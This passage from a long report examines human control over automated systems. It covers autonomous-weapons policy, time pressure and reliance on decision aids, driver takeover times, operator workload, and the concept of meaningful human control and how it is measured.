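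Leaving "appropriate" undefined is practical because a torpedo defence and a drone over a city need different arrangements, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to say that a weapon has failed the standard. The Army's experience with "positive human control" suggests that units may interpret an undefined term to mean whatever arrangement they already have.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

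Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's members have asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it should be binding. The group is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

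In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold additional consultations in New York. Such votes do not bind states, and as of early October 2026 there was no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

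The group's chair has circulated a draft that refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" is not in the American formula and brings the draft closer to what supporters of meaningful human control want, but "context-appropriate" leaves much the same room for interpretation. A state could accept this wording and still operate a missile defence that fires unless a person vetoes it. It would have more difficulty justifying rushed approvals of targets that pose no immediate threat, if other states could find out how the approvals worked. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection in November could keep even this wording out of an agreement.

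## Time pressure: decisions with seconds or minutes to spare

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for a single decision. Operators can also run short of time when no single decision is urgent, because requests arrive faster than anyone can check them. A driver who has been watching a film while the car drives itself may have to take over within seconds, without knowing what is on the road. Researchers have mostly studied these situations separately, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Giving a driver ten seconds instead of five helps them take over, but when an operator already has a growing backlog, spending longer on each request makes it grow faster.

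### One decision with a short deadline

Experiments on deadlines usually give people an automated aid, vary the time they have, and record how often they follow its advice. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) used a simulated drone search for targets. People with less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations were more likely to depend on it. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. In related work, Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, a mistake that time pressure corrected.

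Haste can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how often the aid is right. Suppose, for illustration, that people with plenty of time accept 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, while people in a hurry accept 90% and 60%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, haste raises the share of correct decisions from 79% to 87.5%. If the aid is right only half the time, haste lowers it from 70% to 65%. Haste makes no difference to the share when the aid is right two-thirds of the time.

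With either aid, the hurried person rejects only 40% of the wrong recommendations, down from 60% without time pressure. A manager who looked only at correct decisions would conclude that hurrying did no harm with the better aid, even though its users were catching a smaller share of its errors.

The kind of advice also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people match weapons to targets with aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. Good advice made decisions faster. With the more reliable aids, wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a choice than when it only organised the information. With the less reliable aids, wrong advice of either kind reduced accuracy. The task was fast, but the experiment did not compare short deadlines with long ones, so it does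 not show whether time pressure changes the effect of bad advice.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured that addition directly. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes using a list of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Some saw one clock for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The others saw no clock. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half credit for second-best choices, the AI alone scored 0.70.

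| Help from the AI | Score, no clock → clock | Seconds per patient | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure worsened the performance of people working alone, and the AI's help prevented most of that decline. But when the AI gave its advice first, time pressure led people to follow far more of its second-best and wrong recommendations. Asking people for their own answer first kept that increase smaller and added 14 seconds per patient.

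In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found no significant increase in reliance on poor advice under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and people who had worked against the clock kept up the same pace after it disappeared. This left little unhurried behaviour to compare with, which probably explains why the results differ. The persistent pace also suggests that operators may keep deciding hastily after an emergency has passed.

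*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports a less favourable result for advice that comes first. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage. Time pressure reduced the performance of people without the aid. It also reduced the performance of people with the aid if the advice came before the inspection, but not if it came afterwards. Neither experiment found any benefit from time pressure, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

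People also answered first in a face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The 129 participants saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. They did so in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after a 10-second look.

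This change does not necessarily mean that haste made people more trusting. After a short look, people make more mistakes, so they disagree more often with an accurate system and have more reason to give way. The system's help raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, well below the 92.3% that people could have reached by always agreeing. They rejected good advice and accepted some bad advice. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 44% of its starting value with a 2-second look and by 31% with a 10-second look. Hua and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two, but each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

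Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice. Cutting the time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. The effect therefore seems to depend on which part of the decision the deadline shortens. People with too little time to study the problem have only a weak answer of their own, so they rely on the machine. Once they have an answer, they tend to keep it if there is too little time to reconsider. If the machine's advice comes first, it can become the answer they keep. This explanation fits most of the results, but the tasks differ too much for it to be certain.

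When an operator's job is to catch the machine's errors, it is safest for the operator to look at the evidence and answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. This takes time, and it may be impossible if the machine has to explain what the decision is about. A designer could still show the evidence for a few seconds before showing the recommendation.

### Ten seconds in a fighter cockpit

Most of these volunteers did unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 military aircrew, who flew a low-level route in a virtual cockpit while drones proposed targets. Every 90 seconds, a picture appeared with a statement about where the target lay in relation to a landmark. The crew member had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement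 was correct. Half of the statements were correct.

In the first flight, the aircrew got about half of these judgements wrong, no better than chance. Eighteen of them then practised the task at a desk for 45 minutes, with feedback after each answer. The next day they got 25% wrong, compared with 43% for those who had not practised, and answered faster.

The practice was clearly worthwhile, but even the trained aircrew got one judgement in four wrong. The experiment did not vary the deadline, so its results can't separate errors caused by haste from those caused by flying at the same time or by an awkward picture. Workload ratings fell equally in both groups, so asking aircrew how hard the task felt would not have revealed which of them could do it.

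Showing more of the machine's reasoning might help, but people need time to read it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and caught fewer of its errors.

### Many decisions arriving together

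An operator can have enough time for any one decision but not for all of them. Drone-control researchers use **operator capacity models** to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. In the simplest model, each vehicle runs acceptably on its own for a while, then needs the operator's attention for a period called the **interaction time**. If each vehicle can run alone for 240 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention, the operator can serve six others while one runs alone, so the capacity is 240/40 + 1 = 7 vehicles.

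Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting time. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what it needs, deals with other vehicles, or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. A simplified version of their correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time. With 40 seconds of waiting, the capacity in the example falls to 240/80 + 1 = 4 vehicles.

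In one simulation, waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. Vehicles that act unless the operator vetoes the action should wait less, but their predicted capacity was still 36% lower than in the model without waiting.

The models also use **utilisation**, the share of time the operator is busy. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The researchers proposed that a serious decline is likely above 70% utilisation, so an operator who looks idle for 30% of a shift may already be at the limit.

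Suppose an operator oversees a fleet of delivery robots and needs 40 seconds to check each request properly. Sixty requests an hour take 40 minutes, or 67% of the operator's time, which is just within the limit. At 120 requests an hour, full checks would take 80 minutes, so the operator could give each request at most 30 seconds, even working without a pause.

Requests also tend to come in clusters. The table assumes they arrive at random and every check takes exactly 40 seconds. The last column covers cases where the operator must start on a request at once or lose it, for instance because the robot needs an answer within 40 seconds.

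| Requests per hour | Minutes of checking needed | Average wait before a check begins | Lost if a check can't start at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 seconds | 25% |
| 60 | 40 | 40 seconds | 40% |
| 75 | 50 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 45% |
| 85 | 57 | 5 minutes 40 seconds | 49% |
| 120 | 80 | Grows without limit | 57% |

When sixty requests arrive an hour and none can wait, the operator misses 40% of them, yet is busy for only 24 minutes of that hour. The average workload seems low because missed requests take none of the operator's time. A manager who set staffing by that average would conclude that the operator could handle more robots.

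An operator who gets 120 requests an hour has to shorten the checks, skip some, or let the robots wait. With shorter checks, the machine's recommendation is likely to influence the operator more, as in the experiments on deadlines. If the operator skips a request, the machine follows its default. If the operator checks every request in full, the backlog grows by 30 requests an hour, and decisions with deadlines eventually come too late.

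An outsider can use this arithmetic to test whether human approval can be thorough. If one person approved 120 requests in an hour, according to a log, the average check took no more than 30 seconds, whatever the written procedure required. A slower rate does not prove that the checks were thorough, because a person with ten minutes per request may still not look.

### Taking over after a period of inattention

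The largest body of evidence on people suddenly having to take back control comes from studies of drivers in automated cars. At level 3 ("conditional" automation) on the standard SAE scale of driving automation, the car monitors the road and the driver may do something else, but must take over when the car requests it. The driver's **time budget** is the time between that request and the point at which the car reaches the limit of what it can handle.

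*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators, and collected 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between conditions, not between drivers.

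Where researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, several circumstances changed the average:

- A handheld device made drivers 1.33 seconds slower.
- Closed eyes made them 1.19 seconds slower than staying alert with nothing else to do, though few experiments tested this.
- A second takeover was a full second faster than the first.
- A longer time budget made drivers 1.35 seconds slower.

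Drivers take over faster when they have less time, so takeover times partly measure how fast drivers think they need to be. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers time to finish what they were doing. In conditions that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly urgent, the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when the urgency was low. A short takeover time under pressure may therefore mean that the driver was quick or acted before understanding the situation.

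Averages also hide the slow drivers. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some drivers may have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions come from such outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to react, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds between drivers. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, the lopsided shape common for reaction times, about one in twelve would need more than 7 seconds. Some of these drivers may have taken their time because there was no immediate danger. But a designer who allows 7 seconds because it is well above the average could still leave a sizeable minority short of time.

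### Hands on the wheel

A driver may grasp the wheel without yet understanding what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 publications, distinguishes between when a driver is physically ready and when the driver consciously controls the car. Studies it cites found that the time people need to become physically ready hardly changes from one traffic situation to another. This suggests that reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex, since a complicated situation should delay drivers if they first had to understand the road.

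Even the better measure is indirect, because researchers usually date conscious control from the moment the driver first turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake past 10%. A startled driver who swerves without looking would also count as being in conscious control. Liang and colleagues report that many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, although an early experiment with that time limit found that drivers' situation awareness was low.

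They therefore propose that a car should predict how long its current driver will need to take over, then add a buffer for understanding the road and carrying out the manoeuvre. In the experiments they compared, drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds, but the recommended budgets gave them another 6 seconds on average. A simple reaction test would leave out most of the time a driver needs, because that time comes after the initial reaction.

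The review finds that results get worse when the time budget is unnecessarily long, and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The right length also varies from person to person. In one experiment, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. To adapt the budget, a car needs an accurate estimate of the driver's condition. Liang and colleagues describe the use of cameras and heart-rate sensors for this as still emerging.

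Regulators now partly distinguish holding the wheel from paying attention. UN Regulation No. 157, a 2021 international standard for cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision, requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins an emergency stop. During this period, holding the wheel ends the automation only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. The car doesn't need this confirmation if the driver overrides the automation by steering, braking or accelerating.

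This rule is better than one that relies on hands alone, and ten seconds is slightly more than the average time budget recommended in those experiments. But tracking gaze can confirm only that the driver is facing the road, and a driver looking straight ahead may still not know that a motorcycle is coming up behind.

### Buying time

To give the driver ten seconds' warning at 130 km/h, a car must identify the problem about 360 metres ahead. It can do this for the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but often not for a tyre lying in the lane. Earlier requests therefore help mostly with foreseeable handovers. For sudden hazards, the car has to brake or steer by itself, as Regulation No. 157 requires when a collision is imminent.

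The car can also slow down. At 80 km/h, it takes about 16 seconds to cover the same 360 metres. Similarly, a drone can circle or a robot can hold its position to give the operator more time to look. As with the meetings that the Friday agents postponed, the delay has its own drawbacks.

Slowing each machine down helps an operator much less when the backlog is permanent. If 120 requests keep arriving every hour and each takes 40 seconds to answer, the longer deadline only delays when requests begin to expire.

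### Fewer requests

Reducing the number of requests shortens the wait. When the delivery operator's load falls from 60 requests an hour to 30, the average wait falls from 40 seconds to 10. A second operator would have much the same effect but would add another salary.

Removing the wrong requests, or too many of them, can cause other problems. If the robots ask only when they are uncertain, they may leave out an important decision, as RockFinder did with the meteorite. An operator who hears from the robots twice a day has no backlog but, like the driver watching a film, lacks awareness of what is happening.

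It would be sensible to start by cutting requests that never needed a person, such as repeated questions with the same answer. The machines could hold less urgent requests and send them in batches at quiet times, which would also keep the operator in practice. They would still interrupt for decisions that are both serious and urgent, and the operator would have time to look at them.

### Stopping as a safe default

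A machine that can safely wait doesn't require a quick answer. If a warehouse robot can't tell whether the object ahead is a box or a crouching person, it can stop. The worst result is usually a delay, and the operator can take several minutes to decide. A safe default protects other people and also keeps the operator in control, because the machine doesn't have to act before the operator decides.

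Stopping is safe only in some places. A car that stops in its lane on a fast road may be hit from behind, so driving to the hard shoulder is a better default if there is one the car can reach. On many railways, the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake so that a burning train does not stop in a tunnel. Designers have to choose a default that suits the place as well as the machine, and that the machine can carry out while something else is going wrong.

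Some situations have no safe default. An aircraft on a collision course can't stop in the air, and it will collide if it keeps its heading. If an object approaching a crowded base could be either a missile or a friendly aircraft, holding fire may kill people at the base and firing may kill the aircraft's crew. The plant robot at the reactor's cooling pipe has a smaller version of the same problem. In all these cases, an operator who doesn't answer in time still affects the outcome.

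### Deciding in advance

When there is no safe default, people can set the rule before the emergency, as commanders do when they choose what a Patriot battery may engage. A well-known case in aviation shows the danger when the people involved do not share such a rule.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision. He instructed the airliner to descend. Moments later, warning equipment in the cockpits directed the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

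Either source of advice could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had given it priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the equipment when its advice conflicts with a controller's. Pilots who follow that rule leave the choice between climbing and descending to a machine, but people decided to trust the machine in advance, when they had time to consider what else could go wrong.

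Like the constraints users set for the Friday agents, a rule set in advance can fail when the machine misreads the situation or nobody foresaw the case. The people who set the rule should therefore also decide who may suspend it and when they will review it. Operators also need to practise using it, since drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and the aircrew made far fewer errors after 45 minutes of training.

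Some decisions are too varied for a rule set in advance and too urgent to wait, and they have no safe default. A fleet manager can limit how often operators face such decisions by running fewer machines per person, keeping the machines away from places where they can't stop safely, or leaving them switched off when nobody is free to answer.

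## Meaningful human control: what it requires and how it is measured

**Meaningful human control** is a standard for judging claims that a person controls a machine. For example, a manager who set a robot's rules last month and an operator who answered its question ten seconds ago may both claim to control it. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. Its principle was that people, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

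Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" preferred "control" to "the loop", which they found ambiguous, and to "judgment", which sounded passive. The word "meaningful" excluded an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that governments and designers took up the phrase without a detailed theory of what it meant. They offer one, and much of the later research builds on it. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the concept has remained vague and contested in law.

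### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a philosophical account of moral responsibility by Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help an injured neighbour, but the fear stops that reason from having any effect. If a machine is part of the process through which people act, the same two tests can apply to people and machine together. This gives two necessary conditions:

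- **Tracking:** the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the effects.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. One is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The other is that people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

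A system can give right answers without tracking the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. To test for tracking, we have to ask what the system would have done if the facts, or people's reasons, had been different. The fact that a drone has never fired at a child doesn't show that it tracks its commander's reasons, because there may never have been a child near its targets.

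Tracing allows responsibility to begin before the harmful act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive. With machines, the relevant knowledge may be spread over several people. Suppose a weapon's programmers and its commander all mean well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The weapon is not under meaningful human control, because the tracing condition requires someone who both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

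The theory doesn't require a machine to obey whoever is operating it. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even if its passenger wants to go faster. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it, which is why the commander is guilty.

Researchers also disagree about whether a reason is a state of mind, such as a driver's wish to get home, or a fact, such as a child in the road. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports an argument that tracking should concern facts, but that facts can't identify who is responsible. A child in the road gives everyone the same reason to brake, so we can't tell from a car's braking whose control it is under. On this view, tracing alone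 should settle responsibility. That seems right for assigning blame, but without tracking we can't tell whether anyone's understanding affects what the machine does.

### Four properties to design for

Engineers can't easily build "responsiveness to moral reasons" into a product. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore proposed four properties that a design team could work towards:

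1. The system has an explicit **moral operational design domain**, and the AI stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. The moral version adds what the system ought and ought not to do there.
2. People and AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system, its context and each other. A driver and a car that each treat the other as being in charge of the steering lack this property.
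3. The relevant people and AI agents have the ability and authority to control the system, so that people can act on their responsibility.
4. The AI's actions have explicit links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a morally important decision should know that they are responsible for what the AI does as a result. An investigator who starts from an outcome should also be able to find the human decisions behind it.

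Part of the third property is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability, which includes skill, knowledge, tools and time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property goes further than the original tracing condition, because it requires links that other people can inspect. Engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers developed the properties through structured brainstorming, so the properties are proposals for good design rather than experimental findings.

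### A click, a flood barrier and a late warning

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the example of software that scores recorded job interviews by applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Suppose a manager receives a list of those who passed and clicks "approve" without knowing how the software produced the scores. An applicant with partial facial paralysis is not on the list because she scored badly. Her paralysis is a good reason to disregard the score, but neither the software nor the manager responds to it, so tracking fails. The manager knows that she answers for the hiring, but tracing also requires her to understand the software.

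Someone else could meet the tracing condition, for example a head of recruitment who studied the software's errors, chose the pass mark and accepts responsibility for both. The manager's click would then be unnecessary for tracing, and it would still not contribute to tracking. It could even mislead an investigator, because the log would link the result to the manager's approval, although the decisions to buy the software and set the pass mark shaped it.

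Conversely, people can have meaningful control over a machine that nobody is operating. Suppose a flood barrier closes by itself when the forecast water level passes three metres. Engineers, the port and the city spent a year agreeing on that rule, weighing flooded homes against delayed ships. They tested the barrier and put a named engineer in charge who understands it and accepts responsibility. If the barrier closes during a storm while everyone is asleep, the system can still satisfy both conditions, because its behaviour depends on reasons that people considered carefully. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking this way, as a match between a system's behaviour and people's reasons more than a direct causal link between controller and machine.

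The barrier can lose this status without anyone changing its program. If the port deepens the channel so that a lower surge can flood the city, the three-metre rule no longer tracks the reasons behind it. Control through prior instructions therefore needs someone to notice when the assumptions stop holding.

The third case is a driver who knows the traffic rules, understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility, but whose car sounds its alarm half a second before a collision. This driver meets the literal tracing condition, which requires understanding but doesn't mention time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently want more, since they add that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. The third property states this requirement directly. The driver has the authority to prevent the collision but, with so little warning, not the ability, so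 responsibility should move to the people who decided when the alarm would sound.

The driver might still share some of the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. A driver who ignored clear warnings about late alarms may bear more responsibility than one whom the manufacturer told to expect ten seconds' notice.

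### Medical triage with three divisions of labour

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) proposes three measures of meaningful human control: whether people feel in control, whether the human-machine team follows the official ethical guidelines, and whether the team's behaviour matches the person's own moral values. A team could meet all three even if the machine made every decision during the task, provided people had instructed it beforehand and felt in control.

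Their experiment mainly explored the feeling of control. Seven Dutch health professionals sorted simulated patients in a pandemic, sending each to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited. Each person first handled 16 patients alone and then worked with a software agent in three ways, always in the same order:

- **Advice:** the agent recommended a choice, and the professional made every decision.
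- **Divided work:** the agent took the routine patients and passed the moral dilemmas to the professional, who could change the division.
- **Autonomy:** the agent decided everything, using values that the professional had given in a questionnaire. The professional could watch but not intervene.

When the agent advised them, the professionals generally felt adequately in control and thought their decisions matched their own values. Yet many took a conflicting recommendation as a sign to change their decision. The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts, but these professionals assumed that the agent represented what doctors generally do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The professionals could overrule the agent at any time, but their mistaken belief about the source of the advice gave it more influence than it deserved.

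When the professionals divided the work with the agent, they liked being able to overrule it, but most found it hard to keep an overview. A bed the agent filled was no longer available for their own patients, so several felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well. Two relied on the agent because they had seen it follow their values. Under full autonomy, all seven were uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for the agent's decisions. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients.

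The questionnaire was a rough form of control in advance. A patient's score started at 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for moderate and 1 for mild. For each preference the professional had expressed about age, profession, gender or family, the agent added 0.25 if the patient fitted it and subtracted 0.25 if not. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care.

Suppose a nurse gives priority to people under 60 and to parents. A severely ill 70-year-old without children scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and a moderately ill 40-year-old mother scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the agent treats their claims to intensive care as equal. If one bed is left, the autonomous version gives it to whoever comes first. The nurse indicated on the questionnaire which groups to favour but not by how much, so she might never have accepted this result. Filling in the questionnaire is not enough to make the agent's decisions hers.

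Seven interviews are too few to establish which design gives people more control, and the fixed order means the effects of the designs can't be separated from those of practice and fatigue. The professionals had little time to read explanations, although they considered them useful afterwards. A later study, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), found that people preferred more involvement to more autonomy for the agent, and that they took on greater moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences of a decision.

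### Counting missed interventions in firefighting

Verhagen and colleagues applied the same idea of divided work to firefighting robots. Their proposed robot would explore a burning building, make routine decisions itself and pass morally sensitive ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim, to an operator. The operator would have to step in whenever the robot mistook a sensitive decision for a routine one. The researchers asked a focus group of five experts on meaningful human control how to measure it, but did not test the proposal with operators.

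One measure is the hit rate, which is how often the operator steps in when the robot mistakes a sensitive decision for a routine one. If the robot makes 20 such mistakes and the operator catches 15, the hit rate is 75%. If the operator also steps in on 35 decisions that really were routine, only 15 of the 50 interventions, or 30%, were necessary. Two of the experts thought the hit rate mattered for meaningful control and the share of necessary interventions did not. But an operator who takes over every decision has a perfect hit rate and soon has no time to think about any of them. All five experts agreed that control is lacking when an operator misses a decision because of overload.

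The experts also discussed an existing method that rates traceability on six-point scales. It scores how involved people are in operating the system, how well they can understand and interact with it, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility. The experts found the method useful but wanted to see every score, not just the final one, because a single number doesn't show which part is weak. They rejected a pass mark because the ratings are subjective and control is a matter of degree. That is a fair description of the concept, but a fire service still has to decide whether to buy the robot, and for that it needs a yes-or-no answer.

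Several experts warned against inferring control from results, because a person in full control can make a bad decision and a robot that nobody controls can get a good result by luck. Verhagen and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures of performance and situation awareness with interviews about why the operator acted or failed to act.

### Drivers and a car that fails silently

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' sense of control with their behaviour more directly. Its experiment used a virtual-reality simulator with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36. The simulated car held 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a country road with oncoming cars. On every automated run, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the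 crash.

Each driver did four runs with shared steering, in which the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel at the same time. Each also did four runs with traded control, in which the automation stopped steering once the driver turned the wheel with enough force and resumed after the driver let go. After each run, drivers rated statements based on three of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties, including a statement about whether they had had sufficient control.

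With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failure than with traded control, a large difference of 1.33 standard deviations. They also used less peak force, kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist and intervened more often. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers defined a reaction in each mode. With shared steering, the driver only had to begin pushing against the automation, while with traded control the driver had to gain authority over the wheel. The researchers detected no difference between the two modes in the average conflict between driver and automation or in the smoothness of the car's path.

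Drivers also tended to rate shared steering higher for control, understanding the car and working together with it, though George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not clearly differ. The researchers had told drivers that they must intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and this instruction seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, regardless of how well the design helped them intervene.

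Drivers' sense of control only partly matched their actual control. Of the two designs, shared steering brought both faster reactions and higher ratings of felt control. But when the analysis adjusted for the design and the other measurements, drivers felt more in control on runs where they reacted more slowly. How close they came to hitting the motorcyclist had no detectable relationship with felt control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control than a small, early one.

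The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and they confirmed one. Drivers who had to push harder against the steering felt that the car understood them less. The car followed a fixed path and had no understanding of the driver, so a manufacturer could probably make drivers feel better understood just by softening the steering.

George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a way of measuring control, not as general findings about drivers. Their participants were young, mostly from a university, and in no physical danger. But even a small experiment is enough to show that a questionnaire about how much control operators feel they have can't replace a test of what they can do.

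### The sceptics' argument

If people can feel in control while exercising little, a legal requirement for human control might do harm. Ben Green makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), for which he surveyed 41 policies. Combined with a related argument about blame by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, it runs as follows:

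1. People cannot reliably do the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. A requirement for oversight nevertheless makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable, so institutions adopt systems that they should have rejected.
3. When such a system causes harm, the blame falls on the operator, who had little power to prevent it.
4. Requiring human oversight can therefore protect the system and its owners better than it protects the public.

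The first premise has the most evidence behind it. Operators who get little information, little time and a ready-made recommendation often go along with the machine. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the same difficulties as reasons why just having an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a standard. But "cannot" is too strong as a general claim. Aircrew who practised judging targets made far fewer errors, and people who gave their own answer before seeing a machine's advice followed less of its bad advice. The evidence supports the narrower premise that people usually fail at oversight under the conditions institutions give them.

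The second premise is about what institutions would have done without the requirement, which is hard to observe. An agency that can say "an official always makes the final decision" has an easy answer to critics, and Green shows how widely policies rely on such assurances. Without the requirement, some agencies would plausibly have dropped a system or tested it harder, while others might have adopted it with no human check.

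The third premise draws on the term **moral crumple zone**, which Elish (2019) coined in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame for missing an open valve. A light on their panel had gone out when the system sent the command to close the valve, even though the valve had stuck open.

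A more recent case shows that an operator can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised the company for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little about their complacency. The local prosecutor decided Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

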